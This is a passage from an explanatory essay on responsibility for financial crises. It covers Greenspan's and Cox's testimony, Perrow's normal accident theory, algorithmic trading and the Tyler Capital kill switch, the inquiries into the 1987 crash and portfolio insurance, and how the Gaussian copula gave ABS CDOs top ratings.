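Greenspan does badly on the test when it is applied to mortgage lending. The committee's chairman, Henry Waxman, told him that the Federal Reserve had had the authority to stop irresponsible lending. Greenspan also had information about the problem. Around 2000, about seven years before the crisis, a fellow governor, Edward Gramlich, came to his office worried about predatory lending, and Greenspan had heard similar concerns himself. He doubted that Gramlich's proposal would work and expected a subcommittee to bring recommendations to the full board. When none came, he presumed that its members did not think the problem serious enough.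 Greenspan said in his defence that he had voted for virtually every regulation the board moved forward. Waxman replied that Greenspan never had to vote on rules that nobody put before him.

Greenspan's best-known remark at the hearing was that he had found "a flaw in the model". The model was his own belief about how the world worked, not software. In particular, he had believed that banks' self-interest would lead them to protect their shareholders. He said of that belief, "I made a mistake", so it would be unfair to treat his whole testimony as an excuse.

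Christopher Cox, the SEC's chairman, had a better case on credit default swaps, contracts that pay out when a borrower defaults. He told the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform that he had no legal power over them. Congress had exempted them from regulation in 2000, when Cox was a congressman. He said only that, knowing what he now knew, he would have questioned every assumption in the 2004 programme that let investment banks use their own risk models. He had been chairman for three years by then, although the programme was voluntary for the banks.

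The former heads of several failed or rescued firms, including Bear Stearns, Lehman and AIG, mainly blamed people who spread bad information and lenders who fled, rather than technology. Hennessey and colleagues summarised their testimony as a claim that each firm had been solvent until then, "and it's not my fault". The commissioners found this unconvincing.

### The objection that these were honest mistakes

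Someone who sincerely trusts a bad model has made an error, which is different from using the model as a pretext. Wallison called the charge of failed risk management part of a "hindsight narrative". He wrote that the Commission had interviewed hundreds of financial experts, and that it was not clear any of them had been confident enough of a coming crisis to bet real money on it. PBS (2008) quoted Greenspan making a similar plea, that people should not expect "infallibility or omniscience" from forecasters. Greenspan (2010) later argued that regulations that require a forecast are likely to fail, and that banks should hold more capital instead.

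Lo and Mueller's *WARNING* (2010) gives this objection technical support. They considered a share-trading strategy that lost about 25% in three days in August 2007, a loss that would be expected once in 6.4 billion years under a normal distribution. They wrote that a longer history of share prices would have done little to explain the loss, because markets change and even unlimited data leaves some uncertainty. This also casts doubt on Greenspan's suggestion that better data would have fixed the models, although he was talking mainly about mortgages.

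The objection holds against the stronger accusation, that executives used models as a pretext, because proving this requires evidence that they knew better. Viniar's remark does not prove that he disbelieved his own figures, and banks that lost billions on bonds they had kept probably trusted the ratings.

But someone whose job was to check can still be at fault even if they were sincere. Hennessey and colleagues, who had little sympathy for the majority's report, wrote that the managers of the failed firms "knew or should have known" that they were risking their firms' survival. "Should have known" describes negligence, which is much easier to establish than the deliberate deception Perrow alleges.

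Wallison also sets too high a standard, because a bank could ask what it would lose if house prices fell without predicting a worldwide panic. According to The New York Times (2009), Goldman's indicators, including value at risk, began to show signs of trouble in December 2006 that justified a closer look. By the following summer, Goldman was the one Wall Street firm not losing billions on mortgage securities. Its models had given a useful warning to managers who checked their profits and losses every day.

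An error is also less forgivable the more chances people have had to learn from it. The economist John Kay (2015) thought Goldman's surprise in 2007 was "just about forgivable", because part of the interbank lending market had broken down in a way the models did not cover. He was harsher about January 2015, when Switzerland ended the franc's fixed rate to the euro and the franc jumped. Some banks had estimated how much the franc could move using data from the years when the rate was fixed. Kay called the failure to imagine that the fixed rate could end "rank incompetence". Viniar had said in 2007 that his experience "makes you reassess how big the extreme moves can be", and in 2015 his successor, Harvey Schwartz, described the franc's jump as a "20-plus standard deviation" event.

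## The view that tightly connected systems fail without a culprit

In his theory of normal accidents, set out in a 1984 book, Charles Perrow argued that certain systems will have a serious accident sooner or later, even if everyone does their job properly, because of the way their parts affect one another. A bank that calls its losses a once-in-a-century event is making almost the opposite claim, that it was unlucky.

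### What Perrow saw at Three Mile Island

Perrow developed the theory from the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979, when over half of a reactor's core melted. As Perrow explained in *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981), a valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. The control room's indicator suggested that the valve was closed, because it showed only the signal the valve had received, not the valve's actual position. Other readings made the operators fear that part of the system was overfilling, so they cut back the emergency water that the core needed. Operators at an Ohio plant had done the same in 1977, and some of the manufacturer's experts thought this was the correct response. So many alarms were sounding that the staff had to turn some off.

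The manufacturer blamed the operators, but Perrow disagreed. *High reliability organizations* (2019) quotes his book: "The system caused the accident, not the operators". In an encyclopedia entry, *Accidents, Normal*, he counted four failures that day, including one in a newly installed safety device. The staff could easily have handled any one of them if it had happened by itself.

Perrow thought two properties made a system prone to such accidents. The first is complex interactions, where parts can affect each other in ways that nobody planned and that operators can't see or quickly understand. The second is tight coupling, where one step follows another with no slack and no time to pause. A university has complex interactions but loose coupling, since a colleague can replace an absent teacher and a dean can reverse a bad decision. A dam has simple interactions but tight coupling, so when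 it fails, people understand what is happening but can't stop it.

Perrow's argument starts from the premise that nothing is perfect, so small failures happen all the time. Designers guard against the ones they can think of, usually one at a time, but failures also combine. A system with 1,000 parts has 499,500 possible pairs of failures and about 166 million possible groups of three, and nobody can train for them all. Where interactions are complex, a few of these combinations will get past the safeguards and baffle the operators. Loose coupling gives the operators time to work out what has gone wrong, but in a tightly coupled system the failure spreads before they can do so. Perrow called such accidents normal because the possibility is built into the system, not because they are common.

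Safeguards added to prevent accidents are also parts that can fail or interact with the rest of the system. At the Fermi reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of metal that engineers had installed as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, retell this case and accept Perrow's point about backup devices, but they consider him too pessimistic because backups are only one way to make a system safer. Engineers can also remove a hazard, simplify the design or loosen the coupling, though these changes usually make the system less efficient. If they are right, people can avoid a normal accident by changing the design.

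### Organizations that seldom fail

Other researchers studied organizations that did dangerous work but rarely had disasters, beginning with aircraft carriers, air traffic control and electricity supply. They called these high-reliability organizations. In *Managing the Unexpected*, Weick and Sutcliffe (2015) attribute their record to five practices. Staff are preoccupied with failure, so they treat a small error as a possible sign of something worse. They are reluctant to simplify, and distrust the first convenient explanation. They are sensitive to operations, so they pay attention to what is actually happening as well as to the plan. They are committed to resilience, so they prepare to contain and recover from errors they did not prevent. In an emergency they defer to expertise, letting whoever knows most take charge, regardless of rank.

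Their example of an organization that did none of this is Washington Mutual, an American bank that failed in September 2008. Its failure can be explained without a theory of complex systems. In 2003 its compliance department checked 270 loans from a subprime lender the bank owned and found a critical error in 40% of them. When a risk officer later warned the chief executive that a regulator was about to downgrade the bank, he replied, "I don't like to hear bad news", and walked out.

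The five practices are less certain to work in a tightly coupled system. Dulac and colleagues point out that air traffic control is safe largely because its designers decoupled it, dividing the sky into sectors and keeping aircraft far enough apart for a controller to correct a mistake. An aircraft carrier in peacetime can delay flights in bad weather. These successes therefore fit Perrow's theory quite well, and they don't show that good management can make up for a lack of slack.

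### The crisis of 2007–08 as a normal accident

MIT Sloan Management Review's *Innovating Our Way to a Meltdown* poses a puzzle that suits Perrow's theory: how could defaults on subprime mortgages destroy banks on two continents? Those mortgages were a small part of the American mortgage market, which was itself a small part of the credit market.

In *A normal accident analysis of the mortgage meltdown*, Palmer and Maher (2010) argue that unusually high defaults were the failure of one component, and that the damage spread through a complex and tightly coupled financial sector that bankers and officials were "ill-equipped to control".

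Guillén and Suárez (2010), in *The Global Crisis of 2007–2009*, explain where the complexity and coupling came from. Banks set up specialist divisions, often in London, far from head office, and nobody understood everything a bank was doing. They treat the Gaussian copula as one of several things that made the system harder to follow. Lehman's bankruptcy affected more than 700,000 counterparties.

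The coupling came mainly from borrowing. By the end of 2007, financial institutions had about three times as much leverage (borrowing relative to their own money) as in the late 1990s. A bank with $10 of assets for every $1 of its own money can survive a fall of almost 10% in the value of those assets. Lehman, Bear Stearns and Morgan Stanley went above $30 for every $1, where a fall of 3.3% wipes out the bank. Many of the new securities also traded privately, with no central market, so a bank that wanted to sell had trouble finding a buyer or even a price.

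Guillén and Suárez attribute these conditions to policy decisions. In 1996 the Federal Reserve let banks reduce their reserves if they used credit derivatives to limit risk. Congress allowed banks, insurers and securities firms into each other's businesses in 1999 without reorganizing the agencies that supervised them. AIG ended up under the Office of Thrift Supervision, which had almost no expertise in the derivatives that ruined the company. Guillén and Suárez would keep the complex products but reduce the coupling by limiting leverage and creating an open market for derivatives.

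Perrow refused to apply his theory to the crisis, and his definition supports that decision. He wrote in *Accidents, Normal* that in the purest kind of normal accident, "no one did anything seriously wrong". He had already excluded the Bhopal chemical disaster and the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* because people had made large, avoidable mistakes. Guillén and Suárez describe much the same bonuses and careless lending as the Commission did. The theory seems much better at explaining how the losses spread than why there were so many bad loans.

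### The careful firm that makes things worse

Automated trading is a closer match. In *Systemic Failures and Organizational Risk Management in Algorithmic Trading*, Min and Borch (2022) found that it has both of Perrow's properties. They drew on 189 interviews with people at 141 institutions and on fieldwork at Tyler Capital, a London firm of about 50 people whose machine-learning system trades futures. American shares trade on thirteen exchanges and more than 40 other venues, and programs on each respond to price changes on the others, sometimes within millionths of a second.

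They also found a firm, Tyler Capital, that followed the five practices. In February 2017 a ship dragging its anchor cut both undersea cables connecting the firm to Chicago, although the network company had laid them well apart so that one accident would not break both. The trading system, which sat next to the exchange's own computers, kept working normally, but staff in London could no longer monitor it at full speed. The head of trading tried a slower tool, judged it inadequate and used the kill switch, which cancels all of a firm's outstanding orders. Firms routinely do this when they are losing a lot of money, but Tyler Capital did it because its staff could not monitor the system well enough.

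Tyler Capital agreed to be named and hoped to set a standard for the industry, so it had reason to present itself well. Min and Borch checked what staff told them against internal documents and their own observations, and they say the firm had probably gone further than most. Even so, the firm took almost 30 minutes to pull the switch, in an industry where Knight Capital lost over $460 million in 45 minutes.

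Min and Borch argue that such caution can, paradoxically, destabilize the market, because a firm that stops trading removes a buyer and a seller when others most need them. They think this happened on 6 May 2010.

Suppose, for illustration, that a share trades at $10.00 and ten firms' programs will each buy 100 shares at every cent below that. A fund sells 8,000 shares. If all ten programs keep buying, they take 1,000 shares at each cent and the price drops eight cents, to $9.92. Now suppose nine of the firms have set their programs to stop buying after the price falls by a certain amount: two after three cents, four after five cents and three after eight.

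| Part of the fall | Firms still buying | Shares they buy at each cent | Shares the fund has left to sell |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 3 cents | 10 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Next 2 cents | 8 | 800 | 3,400 |
| Next 3 cents | 4 | 400 | 2,200 |
| Next 22 cents | 1 | 100 | 0 |

The same sale now pushes the price down 30 cents, to $9.70. At that point the two firms that left first have each lost $84 on the shares they bought. If everyone had stayed, each firm would have lost $28.

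Yet each of those two firms was right to leave. If one of them had stayed while the other eight left, it would have lost $136. If it had been the only one to leave, it would have lost $21 instead of $28, and the price would have fallen only one more cent. Leaving is the better choice in both cases, although all ten firms do best if nobody leaves.

Stop-loss orders, which sell automatically once losses reach a set level, make the fall steeper. If the first two firms also sold the 300 shares each had just bought, the price would drop 36 cents. The example leaves out bargain hunters, who would start buying at some point and are one reason such falls can reverse within minutes.

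Min and Borch suggest requiring market makers, the firms that exchanges reward for offering both to buy and to sell, to stay in the market during turbulence. The contracts they examined did not require this. The London Stock Exchange's standard agreement required derivatives market makers to be present for only half of a normal trading day, and CME Amsterdam's excused them in "a situation of extreme volatility". A stricter duty would have to allow exceptions for cases like the cut cables, where a firm has good reason to stop trading.

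### Layers of defence

Safety engineers often picture layers of defence as slices of Swiss cheese. Each layer has holes, and an accident happens when the holes line up. Haynes (2026), in *From latent risk to market collapse*, applies this model to flash crashes. The layers are circuit breakers, controls on algorithms, monitoring of liquidity (how easily people can trade without moving the price), regulatory oversight and human intervention.

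The model is useful for listing what failed, but it can make a market look safer than it is. If each of five layers failed one time in ten, independently of the others, all five would fail together once in 100,000 times. If whatever defeated one layer defeated them all, they would fail together one time in ten. The layers in Min and Borch's paradox are not independent, because the controls inside each firm drain the liquidity that another layer is supposed to protect.

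In *Computer trading and systemic risk*, written for the British government, Bloomfield and Wetherilt (2012) compared market safeguards with those of nuclear plants. Nuclear engineers specify how often a shutdown system may fail when needed and how often it may shut the plant down needlessly. Bloomfield and Wetherilt found no such formal targets for market controls. They imagined a market that could tolerate a single rogue algorithm, but nobody had yet designed protection against many algorithms reacting together.

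### Whether "systemic" is an excuse

Perrow observed in 1981 that the owners of risky systems avoid the idea of a normal accident because accepting it would be "an admission of liability", even though blaming the system might seem to leave nobody responsible. They prefer to call an accident "unique", like an earthquake, since nobody can be liable for an act of God. Greenspan's "credit tsunami" and Viniar's 25 standard deviations are both explanations of this kind. If owners can't call the accident unique, they say that one part or one operator failed and that they have fixed the problem.

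The theory does excuse traders and plant operators caught in a normal accident, who lack the information to understand it and the time to stop it. Designers and regulators have less excuse, because they have years to consider the risk. Perrow could predict that accidents of this kind would happen, though not their exact sequence of events. He counted at least sixteen serious accidents or near misses in American nuclear power before Three Mile Island and expected about sixteen more within five years. Downer (2010), in *Anatomy of a Disaster*, argues that particular normal accidents are impossible to predict because the small failures that matter look like all the others until afterwards. Someone who knows to expect such accidents and runs the plant anyway has accepted the risk, even if the details come as a surprise.

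This reasoning is harder to apply to a market than to a power plant, which has an owner and a designer. No one designed the whole market in the example above, and no firm chose a 30-cent fall. Only an exchange or a regulator could have changed the rules for all ten firms, so they bear most of the responsibility. They are responsible for limiting the coupling but not for predicting each crash, which may be impossible. Bloomfield and Wetherilt report that experts disagree about whether markets show recognizable signs before they crash.

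In practice, the blame may not move to the designers. Palmer and Maher thought the financial system needed fundamental restructuring, and that one obstacle was the difficulty of labelling those responsible as wrongdoers. Perrow was less concerned with finding fault than with making the people who chose to run a risk pay for it. He suggested that every propane truck in a city should carry enough insurance to cover the buildings it might blow up. Cooper and colleagues' proposal of strict liability rests on much the same idea.

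## Did automated selling make the 1987 crash worse?

In October 1987, share prices fell steeply around the world, both in countries where computers helped sell shares according to set rules and in countries where they hardly did. The crash is therefore one of the few chances to test whether losses would have been smaller without the technology. In the United States, the Dow Jones index fell 31% from the close on Tuesday 13 October to the close on Monday 19 October, with two thirds of the fall on the Monday.

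Three inquiries reported within months of the crash. President Reagan appointed the Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988), chaired by Nicholas Brady. The staff of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the federal futures regulator, wrote the *Final Report on Stock Index Futures and Cash Market Activity* (1988). The Chicago Mercantile Exchange, where most stock index futures were traded, appointed its own committee. The inquiries agreed fairly well on who had sold what, but disagreed on how much the selling mattered.

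### A rule for selling as prices fall

Portfolio insurance was sold to pension funds as a way to get most of the gains of a rising market while limiting losses in a falling one. The firms that sold it used option-pricing models to calculate how much of a fund should be in shares at each level of the market. A simpler rule of the same kind, constant-proportion portfolio insurance, shows the arithmetic.

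Suppose a fund has $100 million and its trustees never want it to be worth less than $80 million, the floor. The $20 million above the floor is its cushion. The fund holds four times its cushion in shares and keeps the rest in cash:

shares = 4 × (value of the fund − floor)

The fund starts with $80 million in shares and $20 million in cash. If share prices fall 5%, its shares are worth $76 million and its cushion shrinks to $16 million. It may now hold only $64 million in shares, so it must sell $12 million.

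| Fall in share prices since the start | Shares before selling | Whole fund | Shares the rule allows | Shares to sell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $80.0 million | $100.0 million | $80.0 million | None |
| 5% | $76.0 million | $96.0 million | $64.0 million | $12.0 million |
| 10% | $60.6 million | $92.6 million | $50.5 million | $10.1 million |

After a 10% fall, the fund has sold about $22 million of shares. This is close to what real funds had to do, since Brady's task force found that a typical model required selling more than 20% of a portfolio after such a fall.

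The floor holds only if the fund can sell on the way down. If prices fell 25% before it could sell anything, the cushion would be gone. On 19 October, the main stock index future, which tracked the S&P 500, fell 29%.

A single fund can follow the rule with little effect on the market. But if funds worth $60 billion follow it, a 1% fall in prices forces them to sell about $1.4 billion of shares. If those sales push prices down another 0.5%, the funds must sell about $0.7 billion more, and so on until the total fall reaches 2%. If the first sales instead push prices down another 1%, the selling continues until other buyers step in. The danger depends on how far a given amount of selling moves prices, and much of the disagreement about 1987 is about that number.

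After the crash, Kim and Markowitz simulated a market of this kind. *Agent-based Models of Financial Markets* describes new runs of their simulation, in which a high proportion of insured investors produced almost cyclical price swings. The swings eventually died down because many of the insured investors had gone bankrupt. The simulation shows that the strategy can destabilize a market, but the paper warns against expecting the simulation to explain much about October 1987.

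### What the computers did and what people did

Portfolio insurance was only one kind of program trading, though people often blamed program trading in general. Another kind was index arbitrage, in which a trader compares the price of an index future with the price of the shares in the index, then buys whichever is cheaper and sells the other. When portfolio insurers' sales made futures cheaper than the shares, arbitrageurs bought futures in Chicago and sold shares in New York. Unlike portfolio insurance, this moved selling from one market to the other without adding to the total.

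This selling was less automatic than high-frequency trading is. Carlson (2007), in *A Brief History of the 1987 Stock Market Crash*, explains that portfolio insurers ran their models only from time to time and traded in batches, because recalculating took a long time and every trade cost money. A person then had to act on the result. Over the weekend before the crash, one adviser told a client to sell 70% of its remaining shares on Monday. The New York Stock Exchange delivered orders electronically through a system called DOT, but printers on the trading floor still had to print them for the specialists, the dealers responsible for keeping an orderly market in each stock.

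People could also ignore the model, and many did. The CFTC's staff interviewed managers of some of the most active pension funds. One had overridden the program and stopped selling around noon on 19 October because futures looked too cheap. A large fund abandoned its insurance program and instead hedged half its shares over the rest of the month. A smaller one completed most of its sales that Monday and bought futures back the next day.

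According to Brady's task force, insurers should have sold $20–30 billion under their formulas over the week of the crash. Its tables of large traders show that they sold about $14 billion between Wednesday 14 October and Tuesday 20 October. They sold less partly because the market could not absorb more and partly because managers overrode their models, so a fully automatic system might have sold more.

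### Brady's account of the selling

The task force had 60 days to do its work, and its staff included people lent for free by Wall Street firms such as Goldman Sachs, Salomon Brothers and Merrill Lynch. These firms did business in both New York and Chicago, so it is hard to say whether their interests favored one city's markets over the other's.

By its account, news of an unexpectedly large trade deficit and a tax bill that made corporate takeovers less attractive started the decline on 14 October. By Friday the market was down about 10%. The insurers' models called for at least $12 billion of sales, but the insurers had made less than $4 billion. Other traders knew how the models worked and could see that more selling was coming, so they sold first, hoping to buy back at lower prices.

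On Monday, portfolio insurers sold nearly $6 billion of futures and shares. One institution sold shares in 13 batches of almost $100 million each. Between 11:40 and 2:00, the Dow fell nearly 9%, while portfolio insurers accounted for about 41% of futures trading, excluding trades by market makers.

The worst of the crash came after 2:00 p.m., when the New York exchange's order system was so far behind that arbitrageurs could no longer rely on it and many stopped trading. Without their buying, futures fell far below the value of the shares in the index. People who might have bought shares took the low futures prices as a sign that a further fall was coming. The Dow lost almost 300 points in the last hour and a quarter.

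Some of those who sold regardless of price were not following a formula. One mutual fund group accounted for about a quarter of New York's trading in the first half hour because its customers were withdrawing their money. The task force thought such sales looked much like the portfolio insurers' sales to others in the market.

Estimates of portfolio insurers' importance vary mainly with what their sales are compared to. Market makers did much of the futures trading, and excluding their trades roughly doubles the insurers' share.

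| Insurers' sales on 19 October | Compared with | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Futures worth $4 billion | All trading in S&P 500 futures | About 21% |
| Futures worth $4 billion | The same trading without market makers | Just over 40% |
| Shares worth just under $2 billion | All trading on the New York Stock Exchange | Under 10% |
| Both | Both markets together | About 14% |

The task force emphasized the 40%. The CFTC's staff, who counted almost the same number of contracts, reported them as 20% of the market.

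### The case for the futures markets

The task force wanted a single agency, preferably the Federal Reserve, to oversee matters that affected both the stock and futures markets. The CFTC and the exchanges, including the Mercantile Exchange, would have lost some authority over futures. The Mercantile Exchange also made money from trading in the contract that portfolio insurers had sold. Its committee of three finance professors and a lawyer wrote *Final Report of the Committee of Inquiry* (Miller, Hawke and colleagues, 1988).

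The CFTC's staff tested the cascade theory, which held that portfolio insurers sell futures, arbitrageurs buy the cheap futures and sell shares, the fall in shares prompts insurers to sell again, and prices keep falling. The staff collected the trades of 16 firms and looked for this pattern in each half hour of trading.

The staff did not find it. Futures had seemed very cheap on Monday morning, but mostly because many large stocks had not started trading and the index still used their Friday prices. When the staff recalculated the index using only stocks that were trading, the gap between futures and the index at 10:00 almost disappeared. Arbitrage made up only about 6% of New York's volume that day, and it dwindled after 2:00, when prices fell fastest. Portfolio insurers did not sell most heavily when prices were weakest, either. A fall caused by trading techniques should also have reversed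 once those techniques stopped. Arbitrage had nearly ceased by 20 October, yet a week after the crash the Dow was only 55 points above its Monday close.

This is strong evidence against the cascade but weaker against Brady's explanation. The task force thought the worst of the fall happened because arbitrage had broken down, so it would not expect much arbitrage at that point. On Tuesday morning the New York exchange barred brokers from using its order system for arbitrage on their own account. This did not calm the market. Futures then fell 27% in a little over two hours while insurers kept selling.

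The argument from recovery also depends on the date used to measure it. The Dow fell 508 points on Monday 19 October to close at 1,738, and according to the task force it settled between 1,900 and 2,000 in late 1987. By then it had regained between a third and a half of the loss, but a week after the crash it had regained almost none. Neither figure isolates the effect of the portfolio insurers' selling, because later news also moved prices.

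Miller and colleagues estimated that other investors had sold three to five times as much on the New York exchange as the insurers had sold in futures. The SEC's staff had pointed out that insurers and arbitrageurs accounted for more than 60% of trading in S&P 500 stocks during three ten-minute periods. The committee replied that anyone could find a higher share by picking a shorter period, since trades happen one after another. It also had the exchange's staff compare price changes with sales by pension funds and brokers over 15-minute periods. The staff found no reliable relationship.

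That comparison could easily miss the effect Brady described. If traders sold because they expected the insurers to sell, prices would fall before the insurers' orders arrived. The committee accepted that fear of these sales might have mattered as much as the sales themselves, though it thought this would be hard to prove.

### Markets without program trading

The finance professor Richard Roll made the best-known argument against blaming computers. In 1988 he compared 23 national stock markets and found that those with computer-directed trading had, on average, fallen less than the others. How strongly each market usually responded to world share prices could explain most of the differences between countries. When he considered several features of the markets together, many of the apparent effects of their trading rules disappeared. In a later review, *Price volatility, international market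 links, and their implications for regulatory policies*, he argued that similar falls in so many countries cast doubt on explanations specific to one country. *Critical Market Crashes* makes the same point, noting that some markets without program trading lost more than the American one.

The timing partly supports him. London's index was already down 10% by midday on 19 October, before New York opened, so portfolio insurers in America could not have been the only reason for selling in London.

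But London was reacting to three days of falling prices in New York, and insurers had been selling on all three. Brady's task force noted that American markets tended to lead the others. A fall that American insurers had made worse could therefore spread to countries that had no insurers. Roll's world index doesn't rule this out, because American shares were a large part of the world market. Countries with computer-directed trading also differed from the rest in other ways, and 23 markets are too few to separate the effects of all these differences.

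In *Structure and Performance*, Bertero and Mayer also studied 23 countries and found no general link between the structure of a market and how far it fell. They thought trading halts and limits on moving money abroad might have slowed trading in some places.

The comparison shows that a market could crash without program trading, but it is much weaker evidence about how far the American market would have fallen without it.

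### Later estimates

Carlson, an economist at the Federal Reserve, concluded in 2007 that portfolio insurance may have helped turn the fall into a feedback loop. He did not think it could be entirely to blame, because so many other institutions were selling. He gave as much attention to the lack of reliable prices and to problems with margin, the cash that futures traders must deposit against their losses. On 19 October the Chicago exchange's clearing house, which collects and pays out this money, demanded about ten times the usual amount. It delayed paying those who had gained, which left some firms short of cash to trade with.

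Economists have since tried to estimate how far sales of this size should have moved prices. *Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes* (Kyle and Obizhaeva, 2013) predicted a fall about half as large as the actual one. The published version (Kyle and Obizhaeva, 2023) described its predictions as consistent with the 1987 price changes. Conventional models had predicted much smaller falls. Kyle and Obizhaeva's model differs mainly in allowing for events to move faster in a busy market than in a quiet one. In two separate flash crashes, one in 1987 and one in 2010, prices fell somewhat further than the model predicted, possibly because the selling was too rapid. In 1929, when selling was slower, prices fell less than predicted. Albert Kyle had worked on Brady's staff, so this check is not entirely independent, but it provides an estimate that the earlier reports lacked.

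If they are right, selling on this scale could move prices a long way. But sales of the same size and speed would have had the same effect if managers had placed them all by telephone. Blaming the technology requires showing that the funds would have sold less, or more slowly, without it.

There is some evidence for this. The task force found that funds with portfolio insurance typically put more money into shares during the boom because they expected to be able to sell quickly. Without it, they would have had less to sell. Miller and colleagues replied that this extra buying could explain only about 5% of the market's rise in 1987. That rebuts the claim that insurance had inflated prices, but even a small extra holding matters if its owners all try to sell it within a few days. However, managers told the CFTC's staff that they would have sold shares if they had been unable to sell futures.

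Automated selling probably made the American crash worse, especially on Monday afternoon and Tuesday morning. A serious fall would probably have happened even without it, since prices were high, interest rates were rising and investors in many countries were selling.

### Whom the inquiries held responsible

Brady's task force did not excuse the people who used the formula. Portfolio insurance worked only if someone would buy whatever the insurers had to sell. The task force called this assumption an "illusion of liquidity", meaning that a market that easily absorbs a few sellers may not be able to absorb all of them at once. The specialists in New York had at most an estimated $3 billion to buy shares with on Monday morning, about half of what the insurers sold that day.

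The insurers could have known this. Carlson cites a *Wall Street Journal* article of 12 October, a week before the crash, which reported concerns that portfolio insurance could "snowball into a stunning rout for stocks". They also had the weekend before the crash to think about the sales they had not yet made. But each insurer had promised its clients protection, and if only one had stopped selling, it would have broken that promise without saving the market.

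The exchanges had not prepared for the volume. Investors sent orders for 396 million shares through New York's order system on the Monday, and its printers could not keep up. Because of the delays, people bought and sold at prices very different from those they had seen. Some specialists bought heavily as prices fell, but 30% of those in a sample of 50 large stocks sold more than they bought. In the over-the-counter market, where dealers traded by computer and telephone, some dealers stopped answering their phones.

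Responsibility for oversight was also divided. The SEC regulated shares and options, and the CFTC regulated futures. The Federal Reserve set the margin on shares, while the futures exchanges set their own. The task force concluded that many people in government, industry and academia had failed to understand that shares, options and futures formed one market. Carlson, whose paper comes from the Federal Reserve, gives the Fed much of the credit for the recovery. The Fed promised on Tuesday morning to supply money to the financial system, and its officials pressed banks to keep lending to brokers.

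### The origin of the circuit breaker

Brady's task force also recommended circuit breakers, automatic trading halts that would give firms time to settle their debts and buyers time to decide what shares were worth. It hoped the halts would also discourage large funds from believing they could always sell. The task force wanted the halts to apply to shares, futures and options together, because closing one market could send the selling into another. It pointed out that trading had already halted in places during the crash, when printers jammed and stocks did not open, and argued that planned halts would do less harm.

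The exchanges introduced market-wide halts in 1988. A 250-point fall in the Dow, about 12% at the time, would stop trading for an hour, and a 400-point fall would stop it for two. The exchanges later raised these thresholds, then set them as percentages so that they would rise with the market.

The evidence from October 1987 on whether trading halts work is mixed. After the Chicago exchange suspended its futures at 12:15 on Tuesday, the Dow rose 125 points in 45 minutes, then lost almost 100 in the half hour after futures reopened. The task force thought the halt had helped by keeping most portfolio insurers from selling. But companies were also announcing plans to buy back their own shares, and Miller and colleagues credited the day's recovery to these plans and the Federal Reserve's promise.

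The prospect of a trading halt can make people sell. Shortly after 1:00 on the Monday, news broke that the SEC's chairman, David Ruder, had mentioned a possible "very temporary" halt in New York. According to Carlson, traders in the futures markets feared they would be unable to close their positions, and sold more. Ruder later said reporters had misinterpreted him.

The fund manager Bruce Jacobs, a longtime critic of portfolio insurance, doubted that a pause in trading would have prevented the crash. In *Jacobs Blames Portfolio Insurance*, he pointed out that after three days of falling prices, investors had already had a whole weekend to think before they sold on Monday.

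## How mortgage-risk models turned weak loans into top ratings

Unlike portfolio insurance, the mortgage-risk models of the 2000s placed no orders, so any harm they did came through the people who relied on them. In October 2008 the International Monetary Fund (IMF) estimated the losses from the crisis at $1.4 trillion. The largest category was $290 billion in losses on collateralized debt obligations backed by asset-backed securities (ABS CDOs). In *The Credit Crisis as a Problem in the Sociology of Knowledge*, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie (2011) used 87 interviews, a third of them from before the crisis, to trace how these securities got their high ratings.

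### From mortgages to ABS CDOs

Mortgage-backed bonds are a type of asset-backed security (ABS), a bond that pays investors from the income on a pool of loans. Banks sold them in tranches that take losses in order, starting with the lowest, as the slices of a collateralized debt obligation (CDO) do. Investors in the lower tranches earn more interest in return for taking losses earlier.

*The Economics of Structured Finance* (Coval, Jurek and Stafford, 2009) uses a pool of two loans to show how pooling loans and splitting the pool into claims can turn risky loans into a safe security. Each loan is for $1 and has a 10% chance of default. The bank sells two $1 claims on the pool. The junior claim fails if either loan defaults, and the senior claim fails only if both do. If the defaults are independent, the senior claim has a 1% chance of failing and the junior claim a 19% chance. But if the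 two loans always default together, the senior claim has a 10% chance of failing, so it is no safer than either loan.

The bank can then pool the junior claim with the junior claim on another pair of loans, and again sell a senior and a junior claim on the new pool. If defaults on all four loans are independent, the new senior claim has a 3.6% chance of failing, although each junior claim in the pool has a 19% chance.

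An ABS CDO is a CDO whose pool consists mostly of tranches of mortgage bonds, which makes it a second round of this process. After the first round, around four-fifths of a typical deal backed by subprime mortgages (loans to people with poor credit histories) already had AAA ratings. The tranches rated around BBB, near the bottom of investment grade, were harder to sell. "Mezzanine" ABS CDOs bought these tranches and issued new securities against them, most of which got AAA ratings.

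*Lemons and CDOs* (Faltin-Traeger and Mayer, 2012) examined a sample of 528 CDOs. Standard & Poor's (S&P) had given AAA ratings to about 30% of the securities in the pools, by value, and to over 80% of the securities that the CDOs issued. AAA securities pay less interest than BBB ones, so the pool earned more than the CDO had to pay its investors, and the bank that built the CDO kept most of the difference. Banks issued a little over $20 billion of ABS CDOs in 2001 and $308 billion in 2006.

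### The one-factor Gaussian copula

The CDOs' ratings depended on the Gaussian copula's estimate of how likely the securities in a pool were to default together. The probability theorist Oldrich Vasicek developed the simplest version of the copula between 1987 and 1991 for loans to companies. It applies to a very large pool of loans that all have the same default probability and the same correlation with one another.

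In the one-factor form, each borrower's financial health, *A*, has a part that all borrowers share and a part of its own:

A = √ρ · M + √(1−ρ) · Z

*M* is the shared part, which MacKenzie and Spears say people could interpret as the state of the economy. *Z* is the borrower's own luck. Both are random draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The correlation, ρ (rho), lies between 0 and 1 and determines how much the shared part matters. A borrower defaults if *A* falls below a threshold, which the modeller sets so that the chance of default is *p*.

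In a very large pool, good and bad luck among individual borrowers cancel out. The share of loans that default then depends only on *M*, and it exceeds a given share *x* whenever *M* is low enough. If lenders recover nothing on a defaulted loan, the chance that losses exceed *x* is

Φ( (Φ⁻¹(p) − √(1−ρ) · Φ⁻¹(x)) / √ρ )

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a draw from the bell curve falls below *z*, and Φ⁻¹ converts that probability back to *z*. For example, 5% of draws fall below −1.645, so Φ⁻¹(5%) is −1.645.

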